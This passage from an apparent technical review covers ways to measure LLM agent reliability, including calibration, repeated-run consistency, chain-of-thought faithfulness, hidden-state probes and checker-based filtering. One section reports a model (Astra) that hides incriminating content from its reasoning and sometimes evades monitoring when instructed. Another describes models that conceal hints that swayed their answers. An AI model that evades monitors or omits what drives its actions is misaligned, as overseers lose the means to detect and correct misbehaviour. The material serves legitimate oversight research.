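Grouping equivalent samples is harder for agents because different sequences of actions can be equally correct. One run may look up the booking and then read the fee policy, while another does the reverse, and both correctly move the flight to 7 March. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that two actions, unlike two sentences, must be compared by their consequences for the task as well as their meaning. Comparing end states avoids this problem but has the same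 limits as any other state comparison.

Uncertainty in an early step also affects later ones, so a developer can't multiply the confidence of each step to get the confidence of the run. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so the correct confidence for each is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

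Errors clustered in some runs when Qwen3.5-9B was tested as an agent in 512 runs on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. A step was an error if it took the agent further from the goal, according to a planner built into the benchmark. If errors at different steps were independent, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps would predict that 49.0% of runs get that far without an error, but 62.2% did. Part of the reason is that some tasks are harder than others. The measured dependence between errors was 0.079 over all runs but only 0.035 between repeated attempts at the same task.

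Repeated runs also take a lot of computation. In one of the experiments below, a run on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions, takes about 32 steps on average, so eight runs take about 250. An agent that changes bookings needs a separate copy of the database for each run, as in best-of-N selection. The runs also share any errors in their sources. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists content from users and tools as a separate challenge, because it doesn't come from the model's own distribution.

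### How early a failure becomes predictable

Several methods from 2026 estimate the risk of a single run from its trajectory. *TRACER* (2026) computes four signals at each step: how improbable the text was under the model, how much the agent repeats itself, how badly its actions fit the observations, and how poorly the agent and the user are coordinating. A step's risk is the largest of the four weighted signals, and the run's risk depends on its worst steps. If 19 steps score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average over all steps is 0.14, but the average of the worst three is 0.37.

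Behavioral signals such as repetition and stagnation may help because an agent stuck in a loop can assign high probability to every token it writes. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports that neither the probability of the text nor stated confidence predicted failure well on long agent tasks. At the step where a run failed, the average repetition score was 0.981 and the average stagnation score was 0.883. These scores are useful as a warning only if ordinary steps score clearly lower.

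*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured when the common signals become informative. It tested five open-weight models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-zh, and the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. Each model attempted each task eight times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence separated correct from incorrect answers with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal had an AUROC above 0.60. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised that figure to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than confidence alone.

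For two of the models, Li and colleagues also computed measures of agreement over the eight finished runs. The table gives the AUROC for stated confidence and for two versions of semantic entropy. One version counts the answers in each group, as in the example above, and the other weights each answer by the probability the model gave it.

| Model and benchmark | Stated confidence | Entropy from counts | Entropy from probabilities |
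|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp | 0.904 | 0.838 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, BrowseComp-zh | 0.864 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, HLE | 0.763 | 0.783 | 0.690 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.750 |
| GLM-4.7, BrowseComp-zh | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.576 |
| GLM-4.7, HLE | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.538 |

The confidence stated in one run did better than agreement between eight runs on both search benchmarks, but worse on HLE. One possible reason is that a BrowseComp question contains several clues that the answer must fit, so the agent can check its answer before stating its confidence. It may not be able to do this for HLE's expert-level problems.

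Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing their line of search. A keyword detector found such a change in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. But the later steps are closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the change.

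Coding tasks offer some support for the explanation. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents changed direction less often, the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. These tasks differ from web search in other ways, though, including the feedback an agent gets from running a command.

#### Confidence compared with a step count

The halfway point of a run is known only once the run is over, so Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with the number of steps so far, which is available throughout a run. On ALFWorld, the step count predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.76, while Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53. For Llama-3.1-8B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

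These figures pool all the steps of all the runs. Failed runs last longer and contribute most of the late steps, so a high step count is a sign of failure in the pooled data. But step count can't show which of two runs at step 20 will fail, because it is the same for both. Pooling may also explain part of Llama's low score. According to the published figures, its average confidence rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to more than 0.8 in the last ten, and most of the runs that reached those last steps failed. High confidence would then be associated with failure in the pooled data even if, at each step, the agent was more confident in the runs that later succeeded.

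### Calibration and overconfidence

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so 80% of runs with a stated confidence of 80% should succeed. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of runs with similar confidence.

Calibration and AUROC measure different things. Lin and colleagues corrected Llama's confidence with a fitted curve, which reduced its calibration error to 0.000. But the corrected confidence was close to the average success rate of 11% for every step, so it didn't help to tell good runs from bad ones (its AUROC was 0.50). In the search experiments, the final confidence ranked runs well but was poorly calibrated. It averaged 65% when only about 31% of runs were correct. Halfway through, it averaged 77%.

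Other studies find overconfidence of similar size. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods of asking for confidence, and all three gave values above the success rate. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it.

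That explanation fits another result by Kaddour and colleagues. Estimates that agents made before starting tended to separate success from failure better than a standard review afterwards, although the agents knew less at that point and the difference was not always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration. In the search experiments, by contrast, confidence was most informative at the end. The studies used different tasks and different ways of asking for confidence, so a developer can't assume either result will hold for a new agent.

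An agent can also be underconfident early in a run and overconfident late. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one article, and allowed six steps for each. The agent's average confidence was 16.6 points below the runs' success rate at the first step and 32.0 points above it at the sixth. The published gaps and success rates imply that average confidence fell only slightly, from about 49% to 45%. Most runs still going at the sixth step failed, and the agent did not lower its confidence enough to reflect this.

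On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 71.7% of runs, compared with 65.7% for the older model. But it was overconfident at every step, and its pooled calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of the older model.

A model's stated confidence may become less reliable when something depends on it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gave a model multiple-choice mathematics questions, once asking directly for its confidence and once within a game about delegating work to an AI. The model overstated its accuracy by 9.6 points when asked directly and by 19.2 points in the game. The difference in average confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9 in the game. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% within it. A developer who calibrates an agent's confidence in a neutral test should therefore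 test it again under the conditions in which the agent will work.

### Reliability measured over repeated runs

A developer can also use repeated runs to evaluate an agent before release. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four dimensions based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same result by similar means and at similar cost;
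- robustness, whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and rephrased requests;
- predictability, whether its confidence matches its success;
- safety, how often it breaks rules and how severe the consequences are.

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens. The remaining variation in those runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

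Outcome consistency starts from the success rate p of each task. The variance of a success-or-failure result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²,

and the score of an agent is the average over all tasks. (An early preprint of the paper misstated the calculation.) A task that the agent solves nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that it solves half the time scores 0. A task that it always fails scores 1, so a high score can mean that the agent fails dependably.

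Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one always solves the same half of its tasks and never the other half, while the second solves each task half the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. In five attempts, the second agent would solve 97% of tasks at least once but only 3% of them every time. For the first agent, both figures are 50%.

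Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but the formula doesn't fully support this. An agent that succeeds in 95% of its runs can't have a consistency below 0.81, whereas at 50% accuracy any value from 0 to 1 is possible. Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% has an expected score of 0.2 instead of 0.

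Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and newer ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more, but some small models may also score well on consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. Agents tended to use the same types of action in repeated runs but in a different order. A method that compares sequences of actions would count this as disagreement.

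After each run, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 with the full conversation in view, as a measure of predictability. Calibration had improved in recent models, especially Claude models. The ability to tell successes from failures had improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. Even on tau-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, and 26 tasks is a small sample for ranking models.

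The quality of the reference answers also affects these results. Agents appeared more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 checked ones, because a wrong reference answer makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. Their overall reliability score excludes safety, which they report separately so that an average can't hide rare but severe harm. The predictability part of the score is 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and result. An agent that always states its own average success rate would score 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%, even though its confidence is the same when it fails as when it succeeds. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect higher accuracy.

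### Shared errors and majority votes

A common way to use agreement is to take the majority answer of several runs. If each of five runs has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. But different random seeds make runs independent only for a given task, and the success rate varies between tasks. Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks and solves each of the others 40% of the time, making the same mistake whenever it fails. A single run is still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority of five is right on all of the first half and only 31.7% of the second, or 65.9% overall, so voting lowers the agent's accuracy. If its wrong answers differed from each other, the correct one might still be the most common.

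Outcome consistency roughly indicates how much voting can help. An agent with a consistency of 1 gains nothing from voting, because it either solves a given task on every run or fails it on every run.

Using several agents helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, describe an older form of the idea, in which a system runs several versions of a program and the majority overrules a faulty one. This fails if most versions have the same fault. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. An engineer therefore can't calculate such a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts.

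Correlation between two checkers' misses can greatly increase the share of faults that get past both. If each checker misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, this rises to 5.5%.

A checker may also share the errors of the agent whose work it checks. Samani and Atkeson discuss an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange blocks and then judged the plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. The judge may have made the same mistakes as the planner, or it may have accepted almost anything. The plans had already been through a round of self-refinement, which may have removed the errors GPT-4 could recognise.

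However, different runs do not always make the same errors. In the search experiments, the simple count-based entropy separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of about 0.82, which would be impossible if the eight runs always made the same mistakes. Using different models may reduce the overlap in errors further, although Lin and colleagues warn that models with similar training can agree for the same wrong reason. Using different models also can't correct a faulty source. If the airline's website still shows last year's fee, ten agents built on ten different models may all report it, and the error will be found only if one of them checks the fee in the booking system.

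## Written reasoning and internal activations as evidence

Agreement and stated confidence don't show where an error came from. To find out, a developer can read the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted or examine the model's hidden states.

Findings about written reasoning or internal activations can support three different claims. A signal correlates with error if it is more common in faulty runs than in correct ones, which is enough to justify a closer look at a flagged run. It is a cause of error only if changing it would change the result. For example, if an agent writes "probably" more often on hard tasks, the word can predict failure, but deleting it would not fix the error. A signal transfers if it still separates faulty runs from correct ones with another model or on another task.

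### What a reader can find in the reasoning

Suppose the airline agent that moved a booking to 3 July instead of 7 March had first written that the update tool takes the day before the month. A reader could compare this with the tool's description and find the false assumption and the step where the agent made it. A reader can also find skipped checks by looking for conclusions that no observation supports. For example, if an agent writes that a customer qualifies for a refund, the reader looks for an earlier step in which it checked eligibility. In both cases the reader needs the tool descriptions and results as well as the agent's written reasoning.

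The thought explains the error only if it reflects what led to the action. The agent may have copied the date format from an earlier call and written the explanation afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the reasoning mechanisms the model used. This is separate from whether the reasoning or the answer is correct. Nobody can read those mechanisms directly, so researchers look for inconsistent behaviour, such as a model arguing for "yes" both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A.

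### Hints that change the answer

Another way to test faithfulness is to insert a hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biasing feature in the prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Anthropic researchers extended the method to reasoning models in 2025. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and selected the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

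Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the hints were statements, for example that a Stanford professor favoured the answer or that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. They changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

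DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. The definition clearly affects the measured rate. A second classifier, which accepted certain keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the hint about the professor, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Sonnet. A keyword match shows that the reasoning mentioned the professor, while Sonnet looked for signs that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The mention alone may be enough for a monitor that only has to send suspicious cases to a person.

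The experiment may also count some chance changes as effects of the hint. The sixth hint only reordered the options, yet 186 answers moved to the target, compared with 650 after the false claim about an earlier conversation. If incidental changes were as common with the false claim as with the reordering, up to 29% of those 650 changes may have had nothing to do with the claim. The 35.5% acknowledgement rate for the false claim would then be too low.

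Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines the reasoning and the final answer separately in 10,506 responses that gave the hinted wrong answer. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these responses, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A judge that reads only the answer would therefore miss most of the evidence.

Young's first paper interprets the gap as systematic suppression. But the prompt required the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. The keyword lists also include common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a brief reply.

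### Whether the written reasoning causes the answer

Comparing answers with and without a hint tests whether the hint changed the answer, but not whether the written reasoning did. To test that, a researcher has to change the reasoning and let the model continue. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by truncating, corrupting and paraphrasing the reasoning of Claude models. The models could still reach correct answers after some of these changes, and the effect varied by task. Young also cites work from 2026 in which the last 15 to 30% of the reasoning influenced the answer less than the earlier parts did.

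A developer can run the same test on the airline agent by correcting the sentence about the date format and letting the agent continue. If the agent now enters the date correctly, the sentence influenced the action, but if it still enters 07/03, the sentence probably wasn't the cause. Although this is an intervention, it tests a finding from inspection.

Results for one model are weak evidence about another. In Young's main experiment, the number of parameters a model uses per token explained only about 7% of the variation in faithfulness. A model with a high average can also rarely acknowledge a particular type of hint. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall but only 16.7% of those about an earlier conversation.

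### Monitorability in current models

Monitorability is the extent to which a model's reasoning contains the information a monitor needs to detect misbehaviour. It differs from faithfulness because reasoning that omits much of what led to an action can still mention the one fact that reveals misbehaviour, while a mostly accurate account can leave that fact out.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes succeeded in evading monitoring when told to, and OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests with such instructions. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed within unrelated text. The model's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard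 to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

The overview also presents Astra as better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. Its lower monitorability makes this result harder to interpret. If the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, fewer flags could mean that the model misbehaved less or that its reasoning revealed less. OpenAI reports other alignment tests that favour Astra, so the improvement may well be real, but the number of flags alone can't establish it. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

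Future model designs may leave less written reasoning to inspect. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people cannot read any of a model's reasoning.

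### How a linear probe works

Hidden states exist whether or not the model writes its reasoning down. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for signs of error in them. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, trained probes to recognise wrong tool calls in four steps:

1. They had a model write tool calls and recorded its hidden state z at the last token of each call. In a large model, z may contain 8,192 numbers.
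2. They used a benchmark's checker to label each call as correct or incorrect.
3. They fitted a weight for each number in z, so that σ(w·z + b) estimates the probability of an error. Here w·z is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
4. They tested the probe on calls that it had not been trained on.

The last step is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly without learning a pattern that applies to new examples. Yeats and colleagues also penalised large weights to reduce this risk.

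Applying a trained probe takes almost no compute. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes a probe that uses the internal states computed while the model writes a tool call, so the score is ready before the call runs. A system can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

### Probes for wrong tool calls

Yeats and colleagues collected 750 calls from each of 18 open-weight models on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. They left out four models that made too many errors. For most of the rest, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. The probes worked best in the middle and late layers. AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with around 8 billion.

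Probes with these scores still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 90% of wrong calls, they also flagged about 34% of correct calls by the larger models and 50 to 60% of those by the smaller ones. If 10 of 100 calls by a larger model were wrong, the probe would flag 9 of them along with about 31 correct ones.

Yeats and colleagues tested whether probes trained on some types of error can detect others. For instance, they trained probes on wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong data types. The AUROC was above 0.75 for many models, and they conclude that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

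Another possible explanation is that the probes detect which programming language an example uses. The models made far more errors with Java and JavaScript tools than with Python tools. According to the published accuracies, 59 of Qwen3-8B's 84 errors came from the 150 Java and JavaScript examples. A probe that recognised only the language would have an AUROC of about 0.78 for this model. It would also seem to transfer to new types of error if those were also more common in Java and JavaScript. Most of the reported scores are somewhat higher than 0.78, so the probes may well detect more than the language, but only a test within one language could show how much. Yeats and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

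In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found that probes did worse on agents' tool calls. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and kept all steps of a task together so that no task appeared in both training and test data. The table gives AUROC under ordinary conditions. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens as it wrote the call. Disagreement is the share of four sampled calls that differ from the most common one.

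| Model | Probe | Token entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.650 |

None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the probes offered no advantage over token entropy, which requires no training or access to hidden states. In one adversarial condition, the probe for the 14-billion-parameter model fell to 0.431, worse than guessing, while token entropy stayed at 0.758.

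The study's design may have limited the probes' performance. Bhandari and Lingthep used the last layer, which Yeats and colleagues found less informative than earlier ones. They recorded the state before the model wrote the call, and they had only 1,027 training examples across all three models, which they divided further by step.

A state recorded before generation can still help predict other things, such as whether a model will fail a task without tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used probes to make this prediction, which could help detect a skipped lookup. With 900 training examples, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on 2,250 held-out tasks for six models. These results don't fully support the title, because a probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether to call a tool. To test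 that, a researcher would have to change the states, as in steering, and see whether the decision changes.

### Probes for false statements

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token of a long answer and find invented names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled the training answers using web search. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on answers by Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The probe found 65% of the invented items at a threshold that flagged 10% of the true ones.

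Errors in the labels limit what we can conclude from these figures. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probes also target individual items, so they may miss a false statement that connects real people with a real event.

Obeso and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.90 by also training LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, but these adapters can change what the agent writes if they are in place while it generates text. In that case, the method is no longer pure inspection.

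### Performance on unseen tasks

The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues transferred well to two datasets absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.87 on medical questions and 0.86 on mathematics problems. Probes also transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Those trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC on short answers, while those trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

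In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and found much poorer transfer. They scored each probe on how well it ranked answers by reliability, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The table shows the results for one of the best designs, a small neural network that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
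|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training: probability of the answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was more useful than this probe on every unfamiliar dataset. Some of the decline reflects the automatic measure of correctness. When a language model judged the answers instead, the same probe, trained on a single different task, kept 66% of its score on short answers, compared with 51% in the table. Stacey and colleagues found that new probes trained on the unfamiliar datasets could still separate good answers from bad ones, so the hidden states still contained the information, but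 its relation to correctness had changed.

Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 samples from several models and scored individual items, which may explain much of the difference. Transfer also varies within a single study. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) tested two detectors of wrong steps in written reasoning, and the stronger one had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.91, depending on which dataset the researchers left out of its training. A developer therefore needs some labeled runs from a new task before relying on a probe for it.

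### A monitor for premature commitment

An agent that settles on one interpretation too early may ignore later evidence against it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to detect this by comparing hidden states between runs. They had Llama-3.1-70B attempt each of 100 HotpotQA questions ten times and recorded its hidden state at the fourth step. For each question, they calculated the average cosine similarity between runs, which is 1 if the states point in the same direction. For questions with more similar states, the number of steps tended to vary less between runs (r = −0.35).

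A classifier based on these similarities separated consistent from inconsistent questions with an AUROC of 0.97. That result used ten runs per question and included only the most and least variable fifths of the questions, about 38 in all. When Mehta and Datta split all the questions into halves, the same measure scored 0.73 and the best alternative scored 0.85. With only three runs per question, the AUROC on the easier comparison between the extreme fifths was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.94.

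The monitor doesn't show whether the agent settled on the right answer. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for those where it usually repeated the same wrong answer. The difference was not significant, and the two groups overlapped. Probes trained to predict correctness from single runs also failed, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability and can't establish that a commitment was premature.

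Hidden-state similarity also does not appear to cause the stability. Overlap in the text the runs retrieved predicted variation better (r = −0.63), and hidden-state similarity had no significant association with variation after controlling for that overlap. In a separate test, adding neutral filler to the prompt raised similarity from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the runs more consistent.

The correlation appeared again in two other models and on a second benchmark, but at different layers and steps, so a developer would have to recalibrate the monitor for each new task. The correlation disappeared on the harder half of the HotpotQA questions (r = −0.02).

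### Access to the model's internals

All these probes need hidden states, which customers of a closed model normally can't get. Developers with an open-weight model can get them even after a run has ended. Yeats and colleagues generated calls with software that provided only the last layer's states, so they passed the finished text through a second copy of the model and recorded the other layers' states from that copy.

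Customers of a closed model can run its text through an open model and probe the open model's internal states instead. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models. A detector attached to one model usually scored within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC as well on another model's text as on its own model's text. The detector's adapters are in the model that reads the text, so they can't alter what the agent writes.

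All five detectors did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the information needed to detect some errors. The largest model in the test had 70 billion parameters, so the method may be less accurate on text from today's strongest closed models. The method also can't detect an error that shows only in the agent's hidden states, because the open model receives only the text.

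## Turning a verdict into a more reliable result

When a judge, program or probe flags a run, the developer can withhold the result, deliver another run's result instead, have the agent try again, or pass the case to a person. How much each option helps depends on the checker's error rates, how often the agent fails, and whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time.

### Withholding flagged results

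Suppose an agent succeeds at a rate s, and its checker has recall R and false-alarm rate F. If the system delivers only the results that the checker does not flag, it delivers a share s(1−F) that is correct and a share (1−s)(1−R) that is wrong. The accuracy among delivered results is therefore

s(1−F) / [s(1−F) + (1−s)(1−R)],

and the denominator is the share of results delivered.

Two of the judges that Rahman and colleagues tested on TRAVERSE show the trade-off between the accuracy of delivered results and the share delivered. On the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5.5 flagged about 82% of the runs with a mistake and 55% of those without one. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the runs with a mistake and 17% of those without. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and only unflagged results are delivered, screening at GPT-5.5's rates would deliver 40% of results, and 91% of those would be correct. Screening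 at Opus's rates would deliver 80%, and 83% of those would be correct.

We have assumed that these rates apply to such an agent, but they may not. About half of the runs in that test contained a mistake, whereas this agent fails only a fifth of the time, and its failures may be harder to spot. The test's labels also marked mistakes rather than failed tasks, and many runs succeeded despite a mistake.

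Withholding flagged results multiplies the odds that a delivered result is correct by (1−F)/(1−R), where F is the share of correct results withheld and R is the share of incorrect results withheld. Without withholding, the odds are 4 to 1. The factor is 2.5 at GPT-5.5's rates and about 1.2 at Opus's. If R equals F, the factor is 1, so the system delivers fewer results and they are no more reliable.

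Which judge is better depends on how much harm a wrong result does. Per 100 tasks, the agent alone delivers 80 correct results and 20 wrong ones. Filtering at Opus's rates leaves about 66 correct and 14 wrong, and filtering at GPT-5.5's rates leaves 36 correct and 4 wrong. If a correct result is worth 1, a withheld one 0, and a wrong one −c, then delivering everything is best when c is below about 2.1, Opus is the better judge between 2.1 and 3.0, and GPT-5.5 is better above 3.0.

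### The same judge with each response

The table applies GPT-5.5's rates to 100 tasks under two assumptions. In the middle column, the agent has an 80% chance of solving each task. In the right-hand column, it always solves 80 of the tasks and never solves the other 20. Each cell gives the number of correct results, wrong results and tasks without a result. The calculation treats repeated verdicts on the same task as independent, which favours the judge.

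| Response | Every task equally hard | 20 tasks beyond the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 80 / 20 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 |
| Withhold flagged results | 36 / 4 / 60 | 36 / 4 / 60 |
| Retry, up to five attempts in all | 84 / 8 / 8 | 76 / 13 / 11 |
| Run twice and prefer an unflagged run | 84 / 16 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 |
| Pass flagged results to a person | 96 / 4 / 0 | 96 / 4 / 0 |

The last row assumes that the person corrects every wrong result and never makes a correct one wrong. It looks best because the person reviews 60 results per 100 tasks, including 44 that were already correct. Reviewing 60 results chosen at random would leave about 8 wrong results instead of 4, so the judge halves the remaining errors for the same work. With Opus's rates, the person reviews only 20 results and about 14 wrong ones remain, compared with 16 if the 20 were chosen at random.

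### Retrying until the checker accepts

If every attempt has the same chance of success, the withholding formula gives the probability that the first accepted attempt is correct, however many attempts came before it. Retrying therefore raises the share of tasks with a result but leaves the accuracy of those results at 91%. Accuracy would reach 100% only if the checker caught every error.

The outcome is worse when tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent can never solve a task, every accepted result is wrong, and with enough attempts a checker that misses 18% of errors will accept one. In the right-hand column of the table, accuracy among delivered results falls from 91% after one attempt to 86% after five. With unlimited attempts, it falls to 80%, the same as with no checker.

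Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short programming tasks. They used the HumanEval benchmark's tests as the checker and the much longer HumanEval+ tests as the truth. They generated at least 200 solutions per task with each model, then measured what share of the solutions that passed the short tests failed the long ones. This share was larger for weaker models. For several of them, accepted solutions were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

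They also looked for the best number of attempts when a correct solution earns 1, no solution earns 0, and a wrong solution carries a penalty between 0 and 8. Even with free computation, the best number was often below ten. For a weak model and a high penalty, the best number could be zero.

The mixed set of tasks in the table shows why the best number of attempts is finite. The first attempt adds ten correct results for each wrong one. The third adds 4.5, the sixth 1.4 and the seventh 0.9, because the solvable tasks leave the pool faster than the impossible ones. If a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after six attempts. If it does four times as much harm, the limit is three.

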